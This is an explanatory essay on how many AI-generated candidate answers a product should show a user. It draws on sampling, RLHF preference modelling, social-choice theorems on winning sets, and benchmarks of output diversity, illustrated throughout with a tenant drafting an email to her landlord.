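# How many AI-generated options to offer a user

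## What is being decided when an AI offers several answers

An AI system that generates text, images or code can give one answer to a request, or it can give several complete answers for the user to choose from. Each complete answer is a candidate, and k is the number of candidates the user sees at once. A product designer usually sets k once for every user, though a few products let the user change it.

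Suppose a tenant's heating has been off for nine days and her landlord has ignored two text messages. Her lease comes up for renewal in the spring. She asks a chatbot to write him an email. If it offers one draft (k = 1), she gets a courteous, firm message of about 150 words. She reads it in well under a minute, then sends it, edits it or asks for another. She may never notice that the chatbot chose how hard to push him, because she has no other draft to compare it with.

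With k = 3, she might get the courteous email, a warmer one that mentions how much she likes the flat, and a colder one that sets a deadline and mentions his legal duty to make repairs. Reading them takes about two minutes. She is more likely to find one that suits her than if she had been given a single email, and she has also learned that she needs to decide on the tone. She can also move the deadline from the cold email to the warm one.

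With k = 10 she has to read 1,500 words, which takes more than six minutes at an ordinary pace, to send an email of 150. Perhaps the eighth email is better than any of the first three, but she may well have stopped reading by then, and several of the ten will probably be the courteous email with its sentences rearranged. Whether she does better with ten than with three depends on how much the other seven differ and on how well she can tell a good email from a bad one, which in her case means guessing how a man she has met twice will react.

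### Where the different answers come from

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes one word at a time (strictly, one "token", which may be part of a word). At each step it computes a probability for every word that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. In an example from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned" could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Developers usually leave some room for less likely words because, according to Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, always picking the most probable word makes answers less creative.

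How much room depends on a setting called temperature, T. The model gives each possible next word i a raw score z_i, and the probability of drawing that word is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature (T) of 1. At T = 0.5 these become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 they become roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, the top word's probability approaches 100%, so ten candidates would be nearly identical.

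At ordinary sampling temperatures, a model rarely produces the same long answer twice, because the small chance of a different word at each step adds up. If the top word had a 95% chance at each of 150 steps, the chance of choosing it every time would be 0.95^150, or about one in 2,200. Long answers are therefore almost certain to differ in wording, but they may still have the same content, since the model can change many words in an email without changing the request.

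Multiplying the probabilities of an email's words gives the probability of the complete email. This makes the model a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a request, which researchers call a policy. To show k candidates, a system usually draws k times independently from the same policy.

*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) prints ten such draws from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, for a logic puzzle about three unrelated girls, all sampled at a temperature of 1. Olive has a sister, and Keira and Clarissa have brothers. Keira was the first child born in her family, and Olive and Clarissa were the last in theirs. The puzzle asks which girl has an older brother, and the answer is Clarissa. Two of the ten draws name her from the start. The other eight begin by naming Keira, who cannot have an older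 brother because she is the oldest child, and some of them contradict themselves before they finish. A user who saw only one answer would not know about the other nine, and the paper's example of a one-answer screen shows Keira.

The probabilities in a policy come partly from human choices. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then on examples of excellent answers, and then on people's preferences. For this last stage people compare answers to the same request, and each record that a person preferred one answer to another is a pairwise comparison. The developer uses the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal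 Alignment*, summarise it, RLHF assumes that preferences across the population follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Since each answer has a single score, the formula can't represent that some tenants want the warm email and others want the cold one. Cai and Zheng point out that when most users prefer one particular answer, this kind of training tends to make the model produce it almost every time. This effect, called mode collapse, makes further candidates nearly useless.

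Developers pay raters to rank answers, but a user who chooses between answers while doing her own work produces the same kind of data. Cohere's *Sending Feedback*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's models, describes a case much like the tenant's, in which a program requests two polite replies to an email, asks the user which she prefers, and sends her choice back as a preference rating. So the number of options offered, k, partly determines what data the developer has for training the next model.

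### Lists, and answers that a machine has already picked

People also speak of "several options" in two situations where k is really 1.

One is a single answer that contains a list. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) illustrated the public launch of Google's chatbot Bard in March 2023 with a list of five easy houseplants. The whole list counts as one candidate answer, as does a list of songs or restaurants. The model writes the fifth plant with the first four already on the page, so it can avoid repeating itself, whereas two independently generated answers can come out alike. Each item in a list also takes only a second or two to read, and the user can take three plants home, while the tenant will send only one email. A finding that people enjoy a list of twenty films is therefore very weak evidence of how they would respond to twenty emails.

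The other is an answer that a machine has picked before the user sees anything. In July 2024, Google said that Gemini, Bard's successor, drafts several versions of a response, runs a safety check on each, ranks those that remain by quality and presents the highest-scoring "version(s)". The system can produce ten drafts or a thousand without giving the user more to read, though extra drafts take more computing and may make the user wait longer. In Cai and Zheng's mathematical setting, the user picks her favourite from k candidates, but they note that in practice a provider could have a small helper model pick for her, based on her features and past interactions. That spares her the reading, but the choice then depends on a program's prediction of what she wants, and she never sees the cold email that would have made her think about tone.

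A product can combine the two, for instance by generating twenty candidates, discarding seventeen and showing three. In that case k is 3.

The label "best-of-N" is confusing because it has two meanings. In much of the research literature, a reward model picks the best of N answers, while in the coding tools described below, the programmer does.

### What products show

Image generators are the clearest case of offering more than one option by default. According to Midjourney's *Getting Started Guide*, each prompt produces a set of four images. Four pictures are much quicker to compare than four emails, because a person can take them in almost at a glance.

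Coding agents, which carry out a whole programming task without step-by-step instructions, mostly make one attempt unless the user requests more. OpenAI's *Command line options* lists a setting for how many attempts its coding agent, Codex, makes at a cloud task. The default is 1, and the range is 1 to 4, which was still the range in OpenAI's online reference in September 2026. OpenAI's announcement, which a user copied into the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, presented the feature as a way to explore solutions and pick the best approach. In Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, a best-of-n command gives one task to several different models, each working in its own copy of the project. The example in Cursor's *Worktrees* names three models. The programmer compares the results and picks one, and the main copy of the project stays unchanged until she applies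 it. The candidates differ both because of sampling and because each comes from a different policy.

Chatbots normally show one reply. The main exception is an occasional screen that shows two replies and asks which is better, mostly to inform the developer. Google's *Feedback*, the policy for its developer site AI Studio, says that when users vote this way, the company keeps the prompt, the responses, the user's choice and technical details such as which model wrote each response. ChatGPT has had a similar screen. In a forum post titled *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, one user quoted its question, "Which response do you prefer?", and said they delete the chat whenever it appears.

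Google's Bard is the historical example of a chatbot that showed several answers for the user's benefit. Hsiao and Collins presented the drafts as a choice of starting points. TechRepublic's *6 Google Bard enhancements worth exploring* explains that there were typically three (k = 3), the reply on screen and two more behind a button, and Smithsonian Magazine noted that users could also combine text from several of them. In April 2023, 9to5Google (2023) reported that the other drafts often contained little or no additional information, with exceptions such as recipes, and that Google was about to make them "more distinct from each other". That September, Google also began occasionally showing two drafts side by side (k = 2) and asking which one the user preferred, this time for Google's benefit, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bard With Side By Side Drafts* (2023).

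In August 2026, Google's *Use Gemini Apps* still listed a button for viewing other drafts, but only for some prompts and only for the latest response. *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* describes another method, in which the user requests a new version and then uses arrows to move between versions. With this method, k stays at 1 and users see alternatives only if they request them.

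By default, these products mostly show a user one to four complete answers, and none shows ten. These defaults are rather weak evidence of what works. Neither Midjourney's guide nor OpenAI's reference gives a reason for the number four, which could as easily come from screen space or computing costs as from a study of users.

### What the number can change

The choice of k can affect how satisfied the user is, how good her decision is, and how much her pick tells the developer. These are separate outcomes, and a change that improves one can damage another. (Consumer researchers have long argued over "choice overload", the case in which adding options makes people choose less often, choose worse or feel less satisfied, and even that definition runs several outcomes together.)

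Suppose the tenant gets ten draft emails and is delighted with the furious one, because it says what she has felt for nine days. She sends it, and the landlord, who might have sent a plumber in response to the courteous version, becomes more stubborn. The developer now has a record that she chose the furious email over nine others, and if it trains on enough such records, future tenants will get angrier emails.

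Offering several answers can also make users less satisfied but improve their decisions. One person Swoopes and colleagues interviewed about the logic puzzle said they would have been inclined to trust a single answer, but a batch of conflicting answers showed that the system "has no idea what it's talking about". This person thought less of the product but was less likely to believe a wrong answer. Another participant, who had asked for advice on work-life balance, trusted the system more with ten answers because there was always something in them to approve of. Having that choice is pleasant, but it also makes it easy for users to have their existing views confirmed. These are two of nineteen participants, and the study's questionnaires showed no significant effect of the number of answers on trust or workload, so the interviews show what can happen but not how often.

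A developer can get feedback even when k is 1. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can bring the whole conversation into training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. But each of these ratings covers only one answer, and a pairwise comparison needs at least two. Developers who want comparisons therefore have a reason to offer two answers, even though a user who wanted one email may not want to read a second.

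A second reply also doesn't guarantee a useful comparison. In a forum post titled *Stupid Feature*, a ChatGPT user complained of two replies that were practically the same except for a capital letter at the start, and of other occasions when both replies were wrong and the user was still asked for a preference. A vote between near-identical replies is close to random. A vote between two wrong replies records which one the user preferred, but not that the user would have rejected both. Bard's side-by-side screen let people answer that they had no preference, which solves the problem of identical replies, but the developer still can't tell whether both answers were good or both were bad.

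## Estimating what each extra answer adds

A second draft of an email can help for two reasons. Tenants who type the same request don't all want the same email, so two different drafts will suit more of them than one will. Drafts also vary in quality, so for a single tenant, the better of two tends to beat one taken at random. Both gains are easiest to calculate for an ideal chooser, who reads every draft without any time or effort and always picks the one that is best for her. Real users gain less because reading takes time and they sometimes pick the wrong draft.

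### Users who want different things

Cai and Zheng (posted January 2026, revised November 2026) treat differing tastes as a contest. A system draws k candidate answers to a request, a rival gives a single answer, and a random member of the population compares them. The system wins if that person likes any of its candidates at least as much as the rival's answer, so an identical answer counts as a win. The win rate is the probability that the system wins. A system has "robust alignment" at level f(k) if its win rate is at least f(k) for every request and against every possible single-answer rival, including one built specifically to beat it.

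Their main theorem is that the highest level anyone can guarantee, whatever the population's tastes, is

f(k) = k / (k + 1)

| Candidates (k) | Guaranteed win rate | Added by the last candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | |
| 2 | 67% | 16.7 points |
| 3 | 75% | 8.3 points |
| 4 | 80% | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 83% | 3.3 points |
| 9 | 90% | 1.1 points |

Going from one candidate to three adds 25 points. Going from four to nine adds only ten, and more than doubles the reading.

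A win rate of 75% means that, averaged over the random draws, no more than a quarter of tenants would prefer any single alternative email to all three on their screens. It doesn't mean that three-quarters of tenants are happy. The theorem covers only alternatives that treat everyone who types the request alike. A chatbot that first asked the tenant how she gets on with her landlord might therefore do better with one email than this system does with three. If she volunteers that he reacts badly to threats, fewer people share her request, and they probably agree more about what they want, so one or two emails may achieve a higher win rate than the table suggests.

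The fraction follows from symmetry. Suppose k = 3 and the rival draws its email from the same policy as the system. All four emails then come from one source, so each is equally likely to be the tenant's favourite. The rival wins at most one time in four, rather than exactly one in four, because the system wins if the rival's email duplicates one of its own. The system therefore wins at least three times in four, and the same argument gives a minimum of k/(k + 1) for any k.

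No system can guarantee more than this. Cai and Zheng prove it using a population in which every possible ranking of the available emails is equally common. Whichever three emails the system shows, any email it leaves out is the favourite of the four for exactly a quarter of users. The system can exceed 75% only if it happens to show the rival's own email. With 100 possible emails, that possibility raises the ceiling to 75.75%, and the advantage shrinks towards zero as the number of possible emails grows. Real users' tastes overlap more, so a well-chosen policy will often do better than the table, which gives a floor for the hardest population and assumes an ideal chooser.

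### The game that reaches the limit

The symmetry argument covers only a rival that copies the system. To hold off every rival, the system needs the right policy, which Cai and Zheng find using a game with k + 1 players.

With k = 2, there are three players. Each chooses a policy and draws one email from it, and a random tenant reads all three emails. A player scores if the tenant strictly prefers that player's email to both of the others. Players whose emails match score nothing, so players benefit from submitting an email that a fair number of tenants love and the other players seldom submit.

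In a symmetric Nash equilibrium of this game, all three players use the same policy and none could score more by switching alone. Standard results guarantee that at least one such equilibrium exists. By the symmetry argument, each player in it scores at most a third of the time. Since no switch would improve on that, no policy can beat two draws from the equilibrium policy more than a third of the time. Those two draws therefore win at least two-thirds of the time against any rival, which is the limit for k = 2.

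With k = 1, the game has two players and reduces to Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), an existing training method that looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy.

A system that picks uniformly at random from all possible answers would also satisfy nearly everyone, but only with k comparable to the number of possible answers. The equilibrium policy does far better because it spreads its choices over the answers people want. At k = 3, for instance, any email that is the favourite of more than a quarter of tenants must have some chance of appearing, or a rival could win too often by always sending that email.

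Cai and Zheng's work is theoretical so far, and they report no experiments on language models. Their revised paper describes a training procedure that converges to an optimal policy, but they do not show how long that would take. The procedure also requires information about what the population prefers, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that training methods struggle to learn varied preferences from existing datasets because the answers in those datasets are too alike.

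### Lists that no outside answer beats

The theorem grew out of an older question about elections. In 1785 Condorcet showed that majority preferences can run in a circle. Suppose a chatbot must send all tenants the same email, and they rank the options differently: a third rank them courteous, warm, cold; a third warm, cold, courteous; and a third cold, courteous, warm. Whichever email it sends, two-thirds of the tenants would prefer a particular other email. In longer circles, this majority can be larger. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six voters and six options in which, for every option, five of the six voters prefer a particular other option.

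When no single option can win, a short list might. In *Condorcet Winning Sets*, Elkind, Lang and Saffidine give the example of a university department choosing a fixed time for a weekly seminar. Any single slot permanently excludes whoever teaches then, but alternating between two slots might let everyone attend some of the seminars. They define a Condorcet winning set as a list such that, for every option outside it, a majority of voters prefer something on the list. In the six-voter example, two options from opposite sides of the circle are enough. If rankings are random and there are many voters, almost any two options will do, because each voter has a two-thirds chance of preferring something on the list to a given option outside it, the same two-thirds as in the table for k = 2.

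Some elections need three options. Elkind and colleagues showed that the number needed grows at most with the logarithm of the number of options available. Charikar and colleagues then proved that six are enough however many options there are, and Nguyen, Song and Lin lowered that to five in *A few good choices* (2025). Nobody has found an election that needs four. *Condorcet Winning Sets*, an entry in Epoch AI's collection of open problems, still listed the search for one as unsolved in August 2026.

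*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a short proof for five options. Let t be a number between 0 and 1, say 0.67. There is always some lottery over the options such that, for any given option, at most 33% of voters prefer it to more than 67% of the lottery. If five options are drawn from that lottery, the chance that they all miss a given voter's top third of the lottery is 0.67 to the fifth power, or about 13.5%. So some list of five misses the top third for at most about 13.5% of voters. An outside option can beat the list only among those voters and the voters who place the option itself in their top third, who are at most 33%. Together these groups make up less than 47% of voters, which is short of a majority. In general, for a list of k options, the outside option's share is at most 1 − t + t^k, with t chosen to make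 that as small as possible.

At first sight this is puzzling, since the k/(k + 1) rule promises a 50% win rate with a single candidate and the election result needs up to five. The difference is that an elected list is fixed. A rival can inspect it and aim at its weakest point, whereas a system that draws new candidates for each user presents no fixed target. The gap is large:

| Candidates (k) | Fresh random draws: guaranteed win rate | One fixed list: proven guarantee | One fixed list: highest possible guarantee |
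|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 25% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 38% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 47% | 60% |
| 5 | 83% | 53% | 67% |

The third column comes from the 1 − t + t^k formula. The last comes from elections constructed by Charikar and colleagues, in which, for every list of k options, a share of voters close to 2/(k + 1) prefers the same outside option to everything on the list. The right-hand columns apply to a product that offers everyone the same three canned replies. A product that writes three new emails for each tenant can in principle reach the higher figure, but only on average, and some tenants will get a poor set.

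All these figures are worst cases over every possible set of preferences, but people often differ in more orderly ways. If tenants disagreed only about how stern the email should be, and each preferred the email closest to her own ideal, the median email would beat any other in a majority vote. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (De Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) proves that when voters differ along two dimensions, which here might be sternness and length, and each prefers the option nearest in a straight line, four options are always enough to form a Condorcet winning set. That is a low bar for a product, because such a set can still leave nearly half of users preferring the same missing email to every option offered.

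### Why training for the majority's favourite wastes the extra answers

Suppose there are only two emails, A and B, and 51% of tenants prefer A. If the chatbot shows only one email, it should show A. If NLHF counts two identical answers as a tie, it arrives at a policy that always writes A. Ten candidates from that policy would be ten copies of A, which are no use to the 49% who prefer B. Cai and Zheng use a split like this one, with an arbitrarily narrow majority, to prove that extra draws from an NLHF policy can leave the win rate barely above 50%, however large k is.

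A policy that writes A or B with equal probability is slightly worse for one candidate and much better for several. The share of tenants who find their preferred email on the screen is:

| Candidates (k) | Always A | A or B with equal probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 50% |
| 2 | 51% | 75% |
| 3 | 51% | 88% |
| 5 | 51% | 97% |

Variety loses one percentage point at k = 1 and gains 24 at k = 2. For a split this close, the equilibrium policy gives the two answers almost exactly equal probability. It scores about 88% at k = 2 by Cai and Zheng's more generous measure, which also counts ties as wins. A system that wrote one of each answer would satisfy everybody with two candidates, whereas two independent draws are the same half the time. Cai and Zheng nevertheless favour independent draws, because a model that composes whole sets is harder to train and can't write its candidates in parallel.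 Composing sets helps when there are two clear camps, but in the worst case it gains nothing, since both methods have the same k/(k + 1) limit.

RLHF, the more common method, reaches a similar place by degrees. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 51–49 split gives A a lead of only 0.04 in score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard expression for what training then does to the probability of an answer y:

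new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β × score of y)

The number β controls how hard training pushes towards high scores. If A and B start out equally likely, A ends up with a probability of 51% when β is 1, 88% when β is 50 and 98% when β is 100. A high β therefore turns an almost even difference of opinion into a near-certainty. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first reduce the raters' votes on each pair to a majority verdict. A 51–49 split then enters the data as a unanimous win for A, so training will push B out even with a low β.

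With three or more emails to choose from, RLHF doesn't necessarily favour the one that most people like best. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in the idealised case, its scores rank answers by how often a random person would prefer them to a random alternative, which is an old voting rule called the Borda count. This rule favours compromises. For example, 45% of tenants might like the warm email best, 45% the cold one, and 10% the courteous one, which is everyone else's second choice. The courteous email beats either of the others 55 to 45, so it is a sensible choice for k = 1. But three courteous emails would give 10% of tenants their favourite, while one warm and one cold email would give 90% theirs.

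The best pair here leaves out the best single answer. Elkind and colleagues construct a more extreme case in which about three-quarters of voters prefer a third option to each member of a pair taken alone, yet just over half prefer at least one member of the pair to that option. A team that picks the three highest-scoring answers can therefore end up with three versions of the compromise.

Something similar happens when answers are either right or wrong. Cai and Zheng cite Yue and others (2025), who found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to get at least one correct answer in a large number of attempts.

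It also matters that developers train for the number of answers they will show. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy built for k candidates guarantees only ℓ/(k + 1) if the product shows a smaller number, ℓ. A policy built for nine guarantees 90% with nine on the screen, 30% with three and 10% with one. For a policy built for three, the proven guarantee stays at 75% when the product shows nine.

These are worst cases, but the same problem occurs when most users agree. Suppose 90% of tenants prefer A. The equilibrium policy for k = 9 still writes A only 56% of the time, because it can write nearly half of the nine candidates for the minority and still almost always include A. Nine candidates from this policy include the preferred email for 99.9% of tenants. A single candidate is the preferred one for just 55%, compared with 90% for a policy that always writes A. So a company that trains for variety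 and then shows only one answer has made its product worse for most people.

### One user and drafts of varying quality

One tenant who knows what she wants will value some drafts more than others, and the spread, σ, is the standard deviation of their value to her. If that value is normally distributed and the drafts are independent, the expected value of the best of k drafts is the average plus σ times a number that depends only on k. The last column of the table gives this expected value for drafts that average 60 points out of 100, with a σ of 10 points.

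| Candidates (k) | Expected best, in spreads above average | Added by the last candidate | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 65.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 68.5 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 70.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.13 | 71.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.05 | 75.4 |

The figure for two drafts is easy to check. The better draft's score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The gap between two random draws from a normal distribution averages 1.13 standard deviations, so the better draft scores 0.56 standard deviations above the mean on average.

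The increments shrink for two reasons. By the same symmetry as before, the second draft has a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, but the tenth has only a one-in-ten chance. When a later draft does beat the previous best, the margin is also smaller, averaging 1.13 spreads for the second draft and about 0.54 for the tenth. The expected gain is the chance times the margin, so the tenth draft adds about a tenth as much as the second, although it takes just as long to read.

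The spread in the drafts' value matters as much as the number of drafts. With a spread of 10 points, the best of three drafts is on average 8.5 points better than a typical draft. With a spread of 5, the best of ten is only 7.7 points better. A team would therefore gain more by doubling the spread of its three drafts, without lowering their average value, than by generating ten. Ten emails that ask for the same thing in different words have a small spread, even if they look varied.

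A normal distribution is a reasonable guess for the quality of something like an email, but a poor one for a question with one right answer. If each draw has an independent probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the logic puzzle that Swoopes and colleagues gave GPT-4, two of the ten draws named the right girl from the start. Taking p as 20%, one candidate gives a 20% chance, three give 49%, five give 67% and ten give 89%. Later candidates remain useful for longer than they would under a normal distribution, because most of the early ones are wrong. However, a user gets the full benefit only if they can recognize the right answer, and a user who could do that would probably not have needed to ask.

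Cai and Zheng's theorem also covers users whose liking for each draft includes some normally distributed luck, so it applies to drafts of varying quality too. But a win rate measures how often the user comes out ahead, not by how much, so it can rise while the expected best barely changes. If all the emails are nearly equally good, a third one still raises the guaranteed win rate from 67% to 75%, but the tenant would hardly notice the improvement. A product team therefore needs to estimate σ, in units it cares about, before it can use either table to choose k.

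### Who does the picking

Everything above assumes that somebody finds the best candidate without effort or error. Cai and Zheng acknowledge this assumption, noting that users may not want to inspect a large set and that automatic selectors can make mistakes. They add that their guarantee is about the set of candidates, so the quality of the final choice also depends on whoever makes it.

The k in the formula is the number of candidates the chooser examines. If a helper model chooses, as they suggest, the user need not see all k. A perfect helper picking from twenty drafts would give the tenant a single email 1.87 spreads above average. If she picked perfectly herself, she would get 0.85 from three drafts or 1.54 from ten. The theorem therefore supports generating varied candidates, but it doesn't yet support showing them all to the user.

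That argument has to depend on the user knowing things the helper doesn't. For example, the tenant has met her landlord twice, and the helper has never met him. And if she starts thinking about tone only when she reads the cold email, the helper can't learn her preference from her past behaviour. Where the relevant facts are in the request or her history, as with a preferred length or language, a helper could probably do most of the choosing.

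Researchers often measure whether a model respects a range of views by looking at a set of its answers, which assumes that users see the whole set. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects that, in practice, a user sees one response at a time, and each response depends on what she has already said. Variety across a model's possible answers does little for someone who sees only one of them. Showing several candidates only partly answers this objection, because they all still depend on what the user wrote. If the tenant writes that she is furious and wants the landlord to know it, all three drafts may be angry emails, even if the same model would have offered a calmer tenant the full range.

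## Checking that the answers really differ

If the tenant gets three angry draft emails, she has three times as much to read as with one, and very little to choose from. The best-of-k table assumed that how good one draft is for her doesn't depend on how good the others are. But the same model writes all her drafts from the same request, so they tend to be good or bad together.

### What near-copies cost

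Suppose a developer scores drafts for many different requests out of 100, and the scores have a standard deviation, S, of 10 points. Some of that variation affects every draft for a request alike. If the model misunderstands what a tenant wants, for example, all four of her drafts suffer. The correlation r between drafts for the same request is the share of the variance that they have in common. Choosing between drafts can't recover this common part, which leaves a variance of S²(1 − r). Its square root is the spread, σ, that the user actually gets to choose from, so

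gain from choosing = c × S × √(1 − r)

where c is the figure from the best-of-k table, 1.03 for k = 4. The formula assumes normally distributed values and the same correlation between every pair of drafts.

| Correlation (r) | Spread left to choose from (σ) | Gain from the best of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 points | 10.3 points |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| 0.75 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

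A correlation of 0.75 halves the gain. Two independent drafts would gain 5.6 points, so a user with four drafts that correlate at 0.75 reads twice as much for slightly less. Adding more of the same hardly helps, since it would take over thirty such drafts to match four independent ones. (A team that has measured σ directly, by comparing drafts for the same request, has already allowed for the correlation and shouldn't discount it again.)

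### How researchers measure sameness

Two long emails almost never match word for word, so a developer needs another way to judge whether they are effectively the same. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. The team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on most of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the pairs held back for testing.

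They then drew ten answers from each of 20 models for requests that should have many good answers. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its answers printed in the paper. Eight of the researchers answered the same question and named eight different cars.

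*NoveltyBench* also models a user who, after each answer, asks for another with a probability of 0.8. She has a 51% chance of reaching the fourth answer and a 13% chance of reaching the tenth. The overall score is the average quality of the answers, weighted by her chance of reaching each one, with repeats counted as zero. Four different answers, each rated 7 out of 10, score 7. If the third and fourth repeat earlier ones, the score falls to 4.3, and if the second and third do, it falls to 3.6. A product with only two different drafts should therefore show them first. The 0.8 is an assumption, and a less patient user would lose even more from an early repeat.

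Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", mostly eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees they named. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers that American students gave in an older study. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'.

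One-word answers are easy to compare exactly, but they are very different from emails. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each, with a prompt that told the model to list every answer it could think of. GPT-5.4 still produced only 27 distinct answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 24.

A test that takes less work is to compare the answers' embeddings, lists of numbers that a program computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each model answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, where 1 means identical.

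*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that the similarity threshold of 0.8 is too easy to pass. Metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief express different ideas but share a topic, a length and a style. Between 20% and 32% of pairs like this scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 750 newer metaphors for time by idea, 80.5% used a river, though time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics. A developer who discards every draft that scores above 0.8 would probably lose some good alternatives, since a firm email and a conciliatory one about the same broken heating share most of their content.

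### Which differences matter

*NoveltyBench* mostly treats differences in style, tone and length as trivial. That is reasonable for a car recommendation but wrong for the tenant's emails, because she has to decide how hard to push her landlord. For her, two emails differ if only one sets a deadline, or if only one offers to let the plumber in at the weekend. Changing "I am writing to" to "I wanted to" makes no difference to her.

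In programming, answers really differ when the methods behind the code differ. *GuidedSampling* (2025) reports that a small Llama model used an average of only 2.75 different concepts across 100 solutions to a programming problem. A programmer who compared four of those solutions might well find that they differed only in details such as variable names.

The developer has to decide which differences matter for each kind of request and can then name them in the prompt. For example, the prompt could ask for one email to a landlord that sets a deadline and another that keeps the relationship friendly. The model may write a bad email to meet the request for variety. If the landlord has already threatened not to renew the lease, a hostile draft may be useless even though it differs from the others.

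### Getting different answers from one model

If the answers are too similar, raising the temperature may have no effect. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should remove nearly all the variation, 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before. They included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

Telling the model to be original doesn't do much either. *NoveltyBench* found that a system prompt demanding unique answers was only marginally effective. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a prompt made the embeddings more varied without significantly increasing the number of ideas. Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, and 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

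**Asking for several answers together.** Letting the model see its earlier answers works better than drawing each one independently. In *NoveltyBench*, three leading models of the time roughly matched the variety of eight human writers when each new request included the earlier answers and asked for a different one. *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) found something similar in machine translation. The second of two independent draws repeated the first about 90% of the time, while a model that could see its first translation almost never repeated it. After several rounds, though, showing the model its earlier translations began to produce more repeats than independent draws did.

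Asking for the whole list in one reply is quicker, but quality suffers. Liu and colleagues compared three prompts, each time collecting 50 answers per request. These are averages for a model picked at random from 18 open ones:

| Answers requested per reply | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| As many as possible | 27.8 | 3.7 |

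Quality fell further down the list, and on another set of requests, answers in long lists were about a third as long as single answers. A list of three should therefore lose less than a list of twenty. The quality scores come from a reward model, and Jiang and colleagues found that reward models match human ratings less well on answers that divide people, so part of the measured loss may come from the reward model's bias. For something as long as an email, asking for one draft at a time is probably safer, although the user has to wait longer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that answers vary much less when models reply in a structured format, so developers who collect drafts in a format such as JSON should test for this.

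**Asking for probabilities.** In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask the model for five responses and a probability for each. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but a model asked for a distribution gives something closer to the range it learned before its later training. A stricter version asks only for responses with a probability below 10%, and lowering that threshold increases variety further. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety, measured by embeddings, as asking for one answer at a time.

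Given the trouble with embeddings, the human ratings are more informative. People rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list produced nearly all of the improvement for jokes, but most of the improvement for poems and stories came from adding the probabilities. Both kinds of list reduced quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Liu and colleagues found probabilities no better than a plain list on their own requests, so a developer should try both.

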